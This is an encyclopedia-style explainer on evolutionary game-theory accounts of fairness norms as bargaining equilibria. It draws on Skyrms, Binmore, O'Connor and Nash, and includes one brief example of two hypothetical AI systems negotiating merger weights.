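# Evolutionary explanations of fairness norms as bargaining equilibria

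## What does it mean to call fairness an equilibrium of a bargaining game?

Evolutionary explanations of fairness norms are theories in economics and philosophy that treat ideas of fair division as conventions, which arose because people must repeatedly settle who gets how much. A fairness norm is a shared rule for dividing benefits that people expect each other to follow and regard as fair. Splitting a restaurant bill evenly is one example. The shares need not be equal, so leaving the farm to the eldest child is also a fairness norm in a place where people accept the custom as fair. The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, has mostly small cases in mind, such as who goes through a door first, how long each person speaks, and whose turn it is to wash the dishes. People usually solve these so smoothly that they do not notice there was a problem.

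The tools come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which what a person gets also depends on what others do. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms starts with a very simple one. Two people have a chocolate cake to divide, and neither is more entitled to it. Each writes down the percentage they claim and hands it to a referee. If the claims total 100% or less, both people get what they claimed. If the claims total more, neither gets anything. Skyrms expects almost everyone to claim half, and cites an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which all the subjects agreed to split a dollar evenly. That result is unsurprising, but it is harder to explain why half is the right answer, because informed self-interest permits many other divisions.

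### The demand game

Skyrms's cake problem is a form of the demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each claim a share of something. If the claims fit within the total, each player gets what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, uses a simplified version in which the players divide 10 units and can each demand 3, 5 or 7. The table gives the payoffs for every pair of demands, with player 1's payoff first.

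| | Player 2 demands 3 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | **3, 7** |
| Player 1 demands 5 | 5, 3 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 demands 7 | **7, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy is a plan of action, which here is just a demand. At 5–5, a player who switches to 7 pushes the total to 12 and gets nothing, and a player who switches to 3 gets only 3, so 5–5 is an equilibrium. At 3–7, the low player gets 0 instead of 3 by asking for more, and the high player gets less by asking for less. So 3–7 is also an equilibrium, as is 7–3. None of the other cells is an equilibrium. If both players demand 3, they leave 4 units unclaimed, and either could get them by demanding 7 instead. If one demands 3 and the other 5, the player demanding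 5 could have had 7. Wherever both players get 0, at least one of them could get something by asking for less.

The cells in bold are therefore the game's only pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player makes a single demand rather than randomising. They are all also strict, meaning that a player who alone switches to a different demand gets less. The same pattern holds for demands other than 3, 5 and 7. In Skyrms's version, where players can claim any percentage, every pair of positive claims that adds up to 100% is a strict equilibrium, including 99 and 1.

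Binmore gives two reasons for caring about Nash equilibria. First, if a game has a single rational solution, it must be a Nash equilibrium, since a rational player who knew what the other would do would make the best reply to it. Second, a process of evolution or learning that keeps moving people towards higher payoffs can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. When we call a way of sharing an equilibrium, we are therefore making a claim about why it lasts, not that people like it or chose it. A player who gets 3 in every round may resent the arrangement and still have no better reply.

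Equilibrium selection is the problem of settling on one equilibrium when a game has several, and rationality alone does not solve it here. Player 1 should demand 7 if player 2 will demand 3, 5 if player 2 will demand 5, and 3 if player 2 will demand 7. Player 2 is in the same position, so neither can work out what to demand without first knowing what the other will demand. Efficiency does not help, because every equilibrium uses all 10 units and moving from one to another helps one player at the other's expense. Talk may not help either, because both players know that each would like the other to believe the announcement "I will demand 7", whatever they really intend. Binmore makes the same point about a game in which two hunters would do best by cooperating. Adam has reason to urge Eve to cooperate even if he means to let her down, so Eve learns nothing from the urging.

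Skyrms adds that even a kind of impartiality can fail to single out one division. Suppose the players must agree on a division before a fair coin decides who gets which share. A player who cares only about the average number of units will be indifferent between 5–5 and 3–7, since both average 5. The philosopher John Rawls recommended looking to the worst position one might end up in, and that rule picks out equal shares. But Skyrms asks why both players should be so pessimistic, given that they cannot both get the smaller share.

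### What happens if bargaining fails

The zeros in the table are the disagreement point, written d, which is what each player gets if bargaining fails. O'Connor points out that the disagreement point can represent two familiar ideas of power. One party may have power over another, and use a threat to lower what the other would get without a deal. Or one party may have more to fall back on if there is no deal. Economists who study the division of housework, for instance, have given women a lower disagreement point because economic and legal disadvantages would leave them worse off after a divorce.

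If player 1 has 4 units to fall back on while player 2 still has none, so that d = (4, 0), player 1 will no longer accept 3, because a failed bargain is worth 4. The division 3–7 is then no longer an equilibrium, but 5–5 and 7–3 still are. If player 1 had only 2 units to fall back on, it would still be best to accept 3 from an opponent who demands 7, and all three divisions would remain equilibria. Power can therefore rule out some divisions, but even a sizeable advantage may leave several equilibria.

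### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's own work on bargaining aimed at a single answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out to determine how much each of two rational people should expect to gain from an opportunity to cooperate. The existing theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, supplied such a value only for two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point:

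(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the players' utilities from the agreement, where utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Suppose each unit in the demand game is worth one unit of utility. If both players get nothing without an agreement, the even split is the solution, scoring 5 × 5 = 25 compared with 7 × 3 = 21 for a 7–3 split. With d = (4, 0), the even split scores 1 × 5 = 5, while 7–3 scores 3 × 3 = 9, and no other division of the 10 units scores higher. In simple cases like this, the rule gives each player their disagreement payoff and splits the rest equally.

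A product looks like an odd thing to maximise, and Nash did not start from it. He started from conditions that a reasonable answer should meet, and proved that only this formula meets them all. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list four:

- The answer should not depend on the arbitrary scale used to measure each person's utility.
- It should be efficient, so that no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other.
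- Taking away options that the players would not have chosen should make no difference.
- If the players' positions are exactly alike, they should get the same.

To prove this, we set both disagreement payoffs to zero and rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives each player exactly 1. No available outcome can then give the players a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise 1 each, would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which 1 each is the only outcome that is both equal and efficient, so it is the solution for that set. Removing the unavailable outcomes eliminates nothing the players would have chosen, so 1 each is also the solution to the original problem.

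Nash called such an outcome a fair bargain, but only in a narrow sense of "fair". His symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill, not need or desert. A player with a better fallback gets more, whether the fallback came from thrift or robbery. As Kuhn and colleagues recount, Nash later extended the solution to bargains in which the players choose their threats, which makes coercion an explicit part of the calculation. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derived the solution in another way, by modelling the negotiation itself as a game without binding agreements. The demand game belongs to that approach, but the selection problem returns there because two players who have settled into a 3–7 split are each still making a best reply, whatever split the formula gives.

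### How a convention can choose

Factors other than reasoning, such as history, can determine which equilibrium people play. Driving is the standard example. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the basic game, in which two players choose between two options and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because each driver has every reason to keep to the side they expect others to use. Britain and Japan drive on the left, while France and the United States drive on the right, a difference Binmore attributes to accidents of history.

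The philosopher David Lewis built a general account of convention on cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a convention for Lewis is a self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, because nobody has reason to depart from it while others conform. It is also arbitrary, because another regularity would have solved the problem too.

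A fairness norm could coordinate players in the demand game as the rule of the road coordinates drivers. If everybody in a community expects equal division, the best demand is 5. If everybody expects the elder of two people to take 7, then 7 is the elder's best demand and 3 is the younger's. Both players do better under either rule than with no rule. Two players who pick among the three demands at random get nothing a third of the time and average about 2.9 units each, slightly less than the younger player gets under the unequal rule. Binmore makes this point in remarking that any solution to the selection problem "is better than none". Binmore also thinks that if history had left people with a different way of sharing, it would seem as well founded to them as the present one does.

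Drivers do not care which side of the road everyone uses, but the younger player would much rather live under the equal rule. Lewis's definition of a convention requires people to have roughly the same preferences over the possible patterns of behaviour, so fairness norms count as conventions only in a looser sense. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anybody ought to. Lewis had argued that conventions tend to become norms because breaking one goes against what others want and expect, and they will hold it against whoever does so. This seems plausible for sharing, but the equilibrium explains only why people keep making a certain demand. Their sense that the demand is fair needs some further explanation.

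### Origin, persistence and justice

How a fairness norm arose, what keeps it in place, and whether it is just are separate questions. In the example above, suppose that one group once had 4 units to fall back on and another had none, and that they settled on 7–3. Generations later, the advantage has gone and d is back to (0, 0). The first group's past power explains how the norm arose, but the norm now persists because anyone from the second group who demands 5 meets an opponent demanding 7 and gets nothing. Neither explanation settles whether 7–3 is just.

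Researchers mostly study how fairness norms originate by using models in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the simplest of these models, equal division is the most common result. Norms often persist because people who break them risk more than losing a bargain. On Binmore's reading of the anthropology, members of hunter-gatherer bands share meat largely because the others punish those who don't, first by laughing at them and eventually by expelling them. This kind of explanation also applies to societies with police and courts, because officers and judges are players with their own incentives.

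Skyrms says explicitly that being an equilibrium is not enough to make a division just, because dividing the cake has many strict equilibria and people want to call only one of them just. O'Connor likewise separates research on how actual social contracts emerge from the work, common since Rawls, on what would justify one. How a contract emerged can still bear on whether it is justified. Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if it came about by just steps, and on that view history matters a good deal. But Nozick's principle is a moral claim that cannot be derived from the game's payoffs. Binmore, who denies that any moral certainties exist prior to society, would treat the question of justice as less independent than most philosophers do.

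### A bargain between AI systems

The selection problem also arises in proposals for rival AI systems to merge. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes a scenario by the writer Scott Alexander in which one superintelligent system wants to make paperclips and another wants to make thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so instead of fighting they replace themselves with one successor that pursues the two goals in a 60–40 mix. Such a successor maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, where w₁ and w₂ are the merger weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, trace this form to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi and show that fixed weights can fall short when the parties hold different beliefs about the world. Even when the beliefs agree, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, as *Modeling evidential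 cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the parties as bargaining over them. Alexander's scenario sets them by power. Other weights would generally lead to other efficient outcomes that are better for one party and worse for the other, like the 3–7, 5–5 and 7–3 splits in the demand game.

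## Why would evolution favour equal shares between equals?

In the demand game, 3–7 is as good an equilibrium as 5–5 for two people who already know which of them will take the 7. In most evolutionary models, people don't know this. These models start with one large population whose members look alike, get nothing if they fail to agree, and meet at random, so nobody can follow a rule such as "the elder takes 7". Each person makes the same demand at every meeting. Such a population can settle on 5–5 by having everyone demand 5. A 3–7 split is harder to settle on because it requires people who demand 3 to meet people who demand 7. This gives equal division an advantage, which visible group tags would largely remove.

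The standard model of how demands spread is the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average spread and those that earn less shrink. In the version that Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, use, each generation follows from the last by a simple rule:

new share = old share × (the strategy's average payoff ÷ the population's average payoff)

Here a strategy's share is the fraction of the population using it. Biologists developed the rule for organisms that pass their behaviour to their offspring, with payoffs representing numbers of offspring. It also describes people who copy each other's strategies in proportion to their success, even if nobody has a gene for fairness or any idea of it.

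### A stable mixture of high and low demands

Skyrms's main example allows three demands: 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 of the cake. Let L be the fraction of the population that demands 1/3, and H the fraction that demands 2/3. The average payoffs are then:

- 1/3 for people who demand 1/3, since their demand fits with every other.
- 1/2 × (1 − H) for people who demand 1/2, since they fail only against those who demand 2/3.
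- 2/3 × L for people who demand 2/3, since they succeed only against those who demand 1/3.

Suppose a third of the population starts with each demand. Low and half demanders both earn 1/3, while high demanders earn 2/9. After one generation, low and half demanders each make up 37.5% of the population, and high demanders make up 25%. With fewer high demanders, demanding half now earns 3/8, more than either alternative, and it spreads until everyone demands half.

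Now suppose that 50% start by demanding 1/3, 40% by demanding 2/3 and only 10% by demanding 1/2. Those who demand 1/3 or 2/3 earn 1/3 on average, but those who demand 1/2 meet too many who demand 2/3 and earn only 0.3. They dwindle, and the population ends up split evenly between demanding 1/3 and demanding 2/3.

A population can settle into a stable mixed state in which half its members demand 2/3 and the other half demand 1/3. The low demanders get 1/3 every time. The high demanders get 2/3 when they meet a low demander, which is half the time, and nothing otherwise, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands 1/2 gets it only from the low demanders and so averages 1/4. Such newcomers therefore die out or switch. The mix also corrects itself, because if high demanders become more common, they meet each other more often and their average share falls below 1/3.

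The mixture is wasteful as well as unequal. In a quarter of all meetings, two high demanders get nothing, and in another quarter, two low demanders leave a third of the cake unclaimed. The average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/2 if everyone demanded half. But a single individual who switches to demanding half while the others don't does worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, theorists initially thought that the evolutionary approach might solve the problem of equilibrium selection. Much of that hope rested on the evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made widely known in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any small group that tries something else does worse. Demanding half is the only single demand that passes this test. But the test applies to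 populations in which everyone behaves alike, so it misses the stable mixture above. Even in those populations, demanding half is not the only evolutionarily stable strategy if people can randomise. *Models and Reality* (Barrett, Eells and colleagues, 1999), a review of Skyrms's book, shows that tossing a coin to choose between demanding 1/3 and 2/3 is also evolutionarily stable.

### How large is each basin of attraction?

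Both outcomes are stable, so which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. In the three-demand game, the border between the two basins runs through a state in which 1/2 of the population demand a third, 1/3 demand two thirds and 1/6 demand half. All three demands earn exactly 1/3 there, and a small change can send the population to either outcome. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* (2000), proves that any population with more than 70% half demanders goes to equal division. In such a population, half demanders earn at least 0.35, while low demanders earn 1/3 and high demanders at most 0.2. The proof holds for any process in which the highest-earning strategy grows, not just the replicator rule.

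Alexander and Skyrms estimated the size of the basins of attraction by running the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points for a game in which players divide ten dimes.

| Final state | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |
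| Some demand 0, others 10 | 0 |

In this model, populations evolved equal division between 57% and 63% of the time, whether the players divided quarters, dimes or pennies. When they didn't, they usually ended up close to it. The second most common outcome was always the mixture closest to equality, which for a hundred pennies means demands of 49 and 51.

The 62% is the fraction of possible starting points that lead to equal sharing. It would be the probability that a human society arrives at equal sharing only if all starting points were equally likely, which nobody has grounds to assume. Skyrms acknowledges this limitation in the 2000 paper. A model with two sizeable basins offers a "how possible" explanation, meaning that it shows how equal division could have evolved. The model would explain much more if nearly every starting point led to equal division, because our ignorance of the distant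 past would then hardly matter.

### Waiting for the right mistakes

One way to get a stronger result is to let people make mistakes. If people occasionally make random demands, enough of them may sometimes do so at once to move the population from one basin into another.

In a population of 10,000 in the 4–6 mixture, about 6,667 people demand 4 and 3,333 demand 6, and both groups average 4 dimes. Demanding 5 fails only against people who demand 6, so it earns more than 4 on average once fewer than a fifth of the population demand 6. That happens if 1,334 of the high demanders switch to 5 by mistake at the same moment. Demanding 5 then earns the most and spreads to everyone. Mistakes can also move a population away from equal division, but this takes a much less likely coincidence. Over a long enough period, the population therefore spends most of its time dividing equally.

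The economist Peyton Young showed that as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, the fraction of time the population spends in equal division approaches one. Young calls a state with this property stochastically stable.

The problem is the waiting time. If each person has a 1% chance of experimenting per generation, about 33 of the 3,333 high demanders will try something else in a typical generation, and not all of those will try 5. It would practically never happen that 1,334 of them did so at once. Making mistakes rarer strengthens Young's result about the long run, but it also lengthens the wait. Alexander and Skyrms complain that such an explanation "lives at infinity". Stochastic stability identifies the outcome that is hardest to dislodge, but it gives little reason to expect that outcome within the lifetime of a human society.

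### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms had more success when they dropped the assumption that people meet at random. They placed one person on each square of a 100 by 100 grid. In each generation, everyone plays the ten-dime game with the eight people around them and adds up the payoffs. Each person then copies their most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better than they did.

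Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. In every run where it didn't take over, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 people started out demanding 5.

In the grid model, unlike the earlier one, people play with their neighbours and copy the best performer. To separate the effects of these two changes, Alexander and Skyrms ran 10,000 trials of each of four versions. With fixed neighbours, equal division won about 99.7% of the time, whether people always copied the best neighbour or copied any more successful neighbour with a probability that rose with success. When everyone got eight new "neighbours" from the whole population each generation, the figure fell to 68% under the first copying rule and 70% under the second. Repeatedly meeting the same people therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

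Equal shares spread because a patch of people who demand 5 grows at its edge. Someone one row inside the patch has eight neighbours who all demand 5, and so earns 40 dimes. People on the edge see this and keep demanding 5 unless a neighbour outside the patch earns more. Someone who demands 4 cannot, since eight successful bargains bring only 32. The only threat is a person who demands 6. At best, this person has five neighbours who demand 4 and three in the patch, and so earns 5 × 6 = 30. The neighbouring members of the patch fail only against this person and earn 7 × 5 = 35, so the person who demanded 6 switches to 5 and the patch grows.

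A more extreme demand can succeed for a while. Someone who demands 9 and has five neighbours demanding 1 earns 45, more than anyone nearby, so all the neighbours copy the demand. But this creates a cluster of people who demand 9 from each other and get nothing. Within two further generations, the people demanding equal shares have regained the area they lost and spread beyond it.

Alexander and Skyrms also tried starting with nobody demanding 5. The population fell into a pattern of 4s and 6s, but once they allowed occasional random changes, a single small cluster of people demanding 5 was enough to take over the grid. On a grid, the random changes that lead to equal shares need to happen in only one place, which removes most of the wait for them.

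### When like meets like

People inside a patch mostly meet others who make the same demand as they do. Skyrms had already studied this effect without a grid, by adding a number e to the chance that like meets like. If p(S) is the fraction of the population using strategy S, then

p(S meets S) = p(S) + e(1 − p(S))

When e = 0, people meet at random, and when e = 1, they meet only others who use the same strategy. The chance of meeting someone who uses a different strategy T is (1 − e)p(T), compared with p(T) when people meet at random.

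To find how much correlation it takes to undo the unfair mixture, we compare the two groups' average payoffs. High demanders meet low demanders with probability (1 − e)L, so they average 2/3 × (1 − e)L. Low demanders still get 1/3 from everyone. The groups stay in balance only if these payoffs are equal, which requires (1 − e)L = 1/2.

Next, a few people arrive who demand half. They are so rare that p(S) is almost zero, but they still meet each other with probability e, and get 1/2 when they do. They meet low demanders with probability (1 − e)L, which we have just found to be 1/2, and get 1/2 from them too. Their average is therefore

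e × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 + e/2

This is more than 1/3 when e is more than 1/6, so newcomers who demand half invade above that level and still fail below it.

Skyrms used e = 1/5. The mixture then consists of 5/8 low demanders and 3/8 high demanders, and a newcomer who demands half earns 7/20, which is 1/60 more than the incumbents earn. Skyrms shows that at this level of correlation, every population that contains any half demanders goes to equal division. A fairly small departure from random meetings thus extends the result from most starting points to practically all of them.

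### Why would like meet like?

The strength of that result depends on whether the correlation existed. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, argue that Skyrms gives little reason to believe it did. Skyrms had suggested that people tend to interact with relatives, who resemble them. This makes sense if demands run in families, through genes or because children learn from their parents. But Skyrms also wanted the explanation to cover people who choose demands for themselves, and such people have no general reason to match the demands of those around them. If most people demand 1/3, for example, the sensible demand is 2/3.

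Half demanders are the only ones who gain from seeking out their own kind, which protects them from high demanders. Low demanders get their third from anyone, so they have no reason to care whom they meet. High demanders get nothing from each other, so they should try to avoid their own kind. D'Arms and colleagues simulated what happens when people sort themselves in these ways.

First they set e at 0.2 for half demanders only. The unfair mixture, which had vanished when everyone correlated at that level, became stable again. Skyrms's formula helps to show why. Low and high demanders meet at random again, so each type settles at half the population. A newcomer who demands half then earns 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.3, which is less than the 1/3 that low and high demanders earn.

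D'Arms and colleagues then let high demanders avoid one another to the same degree. By their rough estimate, this made the basin of the unfair mixture about 67% larger. That is consistent with the formula, under which high demanders can now make up 5/8 of the population and still average 1/3. That leaves so few low demanders that a newcomer who demands half again earns 1/4, as if everyone met at random. Finally, they reduced the payoffs of choosy people, because looking for the right partner takes time and may leave a person with no partner. Low demanders don't need to search, so this helped them, and the unfair basin grew by roughly another 13%. Barrett and colleagues likewise expected the unfair mixture to benefit if people choose partners to their own advantage.

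Both sets of critics also doubted that our ancestors often played anything like the demand game. In that game, players submit sealed bids and get nothing if the bids add up to more than there is to share, but people dividing a carcass have no referee to take the meat away. D'Arms and colleagues allow for a looser reading, in which the meat spoils while people argue, or a fight does more harm than the meat is worth. But they point out that such disputes usually arise between people who know each other and can therefore choose whom to deal with. Making the game more realistic thus makes partner choice harder to ignore.

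Skyrms conceded much of this in the 2000 paper. The unfair basin returns if the correlation is reduced far enough, and arbitrary changes to who meets whom can change the outcome of almost any game. But he argued that the result does not require fine tuning. With e at 1/5, small changes to the equations do not change the overall picture. The result also holds if we replace the replicator dynamics with any other process in which strategies grow when they earn more than average and shrink when they earn less.

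D'Arms and colleagues reported that, under sorting by self-interest, the unfair basin only grew as they strengthened both the half demanders' preference for each other and the high demanders' avoidance of each other. Skyrms suspected that strong enough sorting would make the mixture unstable again, but did not show it. Skyrms also accepted that the explanation needs independent evidence of that much positive correlation when the norm evolved, and wrote that the models only begin to explain the equal split.

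The grid partly fills this gap, because it produces correlation without anyone seeking it. Clusters form because people copy their neighbours, not because they recognise other people's strategies or prefer their company. This seems a reasonable picture of small settled communities, and Alexander and Skyrms suggest that it may fit the early stages of human cultural evolution better than random meetings do. It doesn't address partner choice, though, since nobody on the grid can turn down a neighbour who demands too little or too much. How far we should expect equal division therefore depends on whether people inherited their bargaining partners or chose them.

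In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) gives more weight to negative correlation. High demanders who are good at finding low demanders may multiply faster than everyone else at first, but they then run short of people to exploit. A lasting mixture of the two is still "a real possibility" if the pattern of meetings puts half demanders at enough of a disadvantage. Equal division is favoured, however, when people can exchange signals that have no direct effect on their payoffs before they bargain. Temporary correlations then develop between signals and demands, and these greatly enlarge the basin of attraction of equal division before they fade.

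In the models above, the cake already exists, but people often have to work together to produce what they divide. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, combines cooperation and bargaining in one game. Players first choose whether to cooperate, and they bargain only if both do. Cooperation and fair division are both more likely in this combined game than when players face either problem separately.

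### When a dislike of inequality pays

In the models so far, people pass on specific demands. Real people seem to have something more general, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, and to learn from experience what to demand. How they learn can affect what evolves. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Models in which people imitate each other have relied on factors such as reputation or spatial structure to produce fair offers. In some newer models, people learn from their own rewards instead, and fair offers emerge without those factors if the learners give enough weight to past experience and future rewards.

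Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, studies the demand game with two types of people. Selfish people care only about how much they get. Inequality-averse people subtract something for any gap between the two shares, so that their utility is

own share − α × (difference between the shares)

where α measures how much they dislike inequality. There are 10 units to divide, the possible demands are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and α is 0.25 in the main case. Getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is then worth 2.5 to a selfish person, but only 1.25 to an averse one.

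Each person plays 50 rounds with the same partner. They start with random expectations about what the partner will demand and update them by counting the partner's actual demands. In every round, they make the demand with the highest expected utility. Evolution, however, depends only on the units they collect, not on the pleasure that inequality-averse people take in an equal split. It therefore favours a preference for equality only if that preference helps people collect more units.

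The table shows the average number of units that each type collects over the 50 rounds. A pair that divided equally from the first round would get 250 each.

| | Against a selfish partner | Against an averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 228 | 223 |
| Averse person | 236 | 234 |

Averse people do better against both types of partner, but for different reasons. When they face a selfish partner, about 90% of pairs end up dividing equally, 7% favour the averse person and 2% favour the selfish one. Averse people get so little satisfaction from the small share that they accept it only if they are almost certain the partner will demand 7.5, so the selfish partner, who minds the small share less, tends to give way first.

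Two averse people benefit from agreeing quickly, because some of the units go to waste until they do. Demanding 5 is their best choice under most expectations about the other's demand, so they reach a stable agreement after 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish people.

The averse type earns more whoever it meets, so it takes over under any process in which types that earn more grow faster, even if it is rare at the start. Chance can prevent this in small populations, but rarely does. In 1,000 simulated populations of 200 people, the averse type took over 990 times. All ten failures were among the 87 populations that began with 20 or fewer averse people.

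This is a stronger result than equal division's 62% of starting points, and it requires no correlation in who meets whom. But it depends heavily on learning, because the averse person's advantage comes from how people reach an agreement and how long that takes. With α at 0.25, every pair of types has the same three equilibria: 5–5 and the two unequal splits. If people went straight to one of them, they would waste no early rounds, and the equilibria themselves would not favour the averse person.

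The averse type's advantage also depends on the size of the stakes. It almost disappeared when Torsell changed the possible demands to 4, 5 and 6. Two averse people then got 223 units each, while people in every other pairing got 222. Torsell also stresses that the model has only two types of people and one kind of game. Other preferences might outcompete both types, and a dislike of inequality might be a disadvantage in interactions that the demand game does not capture.

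The advantage of being averse to inequality may depend on whether selfish people can plan ahead. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that models of evolving preferences typically restrict the available strategies by assuming that people always play an equilibrium given what they want. Torsell drops that assumption but restricts strategies in a different way, since the learners choose one round at a time and cannot plan ahead. An inequality-averse person gains an advantage over a selfish partner by being slow to accept a small share. A selfish person who could plan might refuse the small share on purpose, to teach the partner to expect an equal split, and perhaps get much of the same benefit without caring about equality.

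## How does Binmore explain fairness norms?

Binmore's theory is about people who deal with each other repeatedly. Only people who expect to bargain again have reason to refuse a small share today in the hope of a larger one tomorrow. In Skyrms's models, a population evolves a particular demand, most often half. Binmore thinks that humans instead evolved a general procedure for finding fair shares, which they can apply to new problems. The shares it produces may well be unequal.

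The procedure resembles Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people bargain over the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls used it to work out what a just society would be like, while Binmore treats it as a rough description of how people already settle small everyday matters, mostly without noticing.

### The game of life and the folk theorem

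Binmore calls people's everyday dealings, taken together, the game of life. Its rules are only those that nobody can break, as Ślepowroński explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*. They include the laws of physics and biology and the limits of current technology. A law against theft isn't one of them, because people can steal.

The game repeats indefinitely, which makes cooperation much easier. Binmore illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose "dove" or "hawk". Two doves get 2 each and two hawks get 1 each, while a hawk who meets a dove gets 3 and leaves the dove with 0. In a single round, hawk is the better choice whatever the other player does. But in a repeated game, each player can play dove until the other plays hawk, and then play hawk for ever. A player who cheats then gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, but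 1 instead of 2 in every later round. So cheating leaves a player worse off if the players expect more than one further round on average.

The folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, generalises this result. According to the theorem, any outcome that gives every player more than their minimax payoff can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players care enough about the future and can easily see what the others do. The minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst Eve can do to Adam is play hawk, and Adam's best response is to play hawk too.

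These outcomes include taking turns. Suppose Adam prefers boxing and Eve prefers ballet. Each gets 2 from an evening together at their own favourite, 1 from an evening together at the other's, and nothing if they go to different places. By alternating, they can average 1.5 each, and neither will break the pattern if the other would respond by insisting on their own favourite from then on.

Such permanent punishment occurs among diamond traders in Antwerp, who hand each other stones without written contracts. Anyone who comes under suspicion loses access to the market. Binmore thinks that punishments between people who know each other well, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned a little away, are usually so slight that neither side is aware of them.

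The theorem explains how people can keep a bargain without an outside authority, but it makes equilibrium selection harder. In a repeated demand game over 10 units, a 9–1 split can last, and so can an arrangement that wastes half the units every time. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* sets out Binmore's argument that only equilibria can last, and that competition between groups and cultural transmission favour the efficient ones. Many efficient equilibria remain, and on his account fairness norms select among them. A leader could also select one, but Binmore infers from recent hunter-gatherers that our foraging ancestors had no leaders.

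### Food-sharing as insurance

Binmore traces the procedure back to food-sharing and uses vampire bats to show that it doesn't require much intelligence. A vampire bat will probably die if it doesn't feed for about sixty hours, and it may find nothing on any given night. A hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which sometimes regurgitates blood for it. Bats do this even for unrelated roostmates, but are much more likely to help those that have helped them before.

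In effect, the bats insure each other against hunger. If Adam and Eve forage separately, they can do the same by agreeing in advance how much a lucky forager should give to an unlucky one. Neither knows who will be lucky on a given day, so each has to consider both roles. Binmore calls this a veil of uncertainty. Unlike the ignorance in Rawls's veil of ignorance, this uncertainty is real. Foragers have no court to enforce their agreement, but the folk theorem implies that they don't need one if they keep dealing with each other and can watch each other closely.

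Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, argues that early humans did not need to be especially clever to sustain such contracts, just as a motorbike rider solves a very difficult mathematical problem without being a mathematician. People can acquire a habit of sharing, and the habit can survive because it coordinates them on an equilibrium, even if nobody knows they are playing a game.

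### From "I may be unlucky" to "I may be you"

An insurance contract makes sense because Adam may be the unlucky one tomorrow. In the original position, Adam has to consider being Eve, even though he can never be her. Binmore wants to explain the step from insurance to the original position without supposing that a complicated new faculty appeared all at once. He suggests that the step combined two abilities people already had.

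The first ability is planning. When Adam plans for tomorrow, he weighs up the payoffs of the different people he may then be, and a cold and hungry Adam wants different things from a warm and well-fed one. The second ability is caring about relatives. According to the biologist William Hamilton's rule, evolution should lead animals to care about relatives in proportion to how closely related they are. A full cousin counts for one eighth as much as oneself, because that is the chance that the cousin shares a particular gene. Both abilities involve a weighted average, the first over future selves and the second over family members. To get from these abilities to the original position, people need only put another person in the place of one of their own future selves.

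Binmore guesses that this spread beyond the family by mistake. People who had dealt mostly with kin treated newcomers, such as those who married into the clan, as kin too. Applying a family rule to a different game usually fails, because an equilibrium among relatives need not be one among strangers. Sometimes, though, the rule happens to produce an equilibrium of the wider game, and the group can then use it to coordinate with outsiders.

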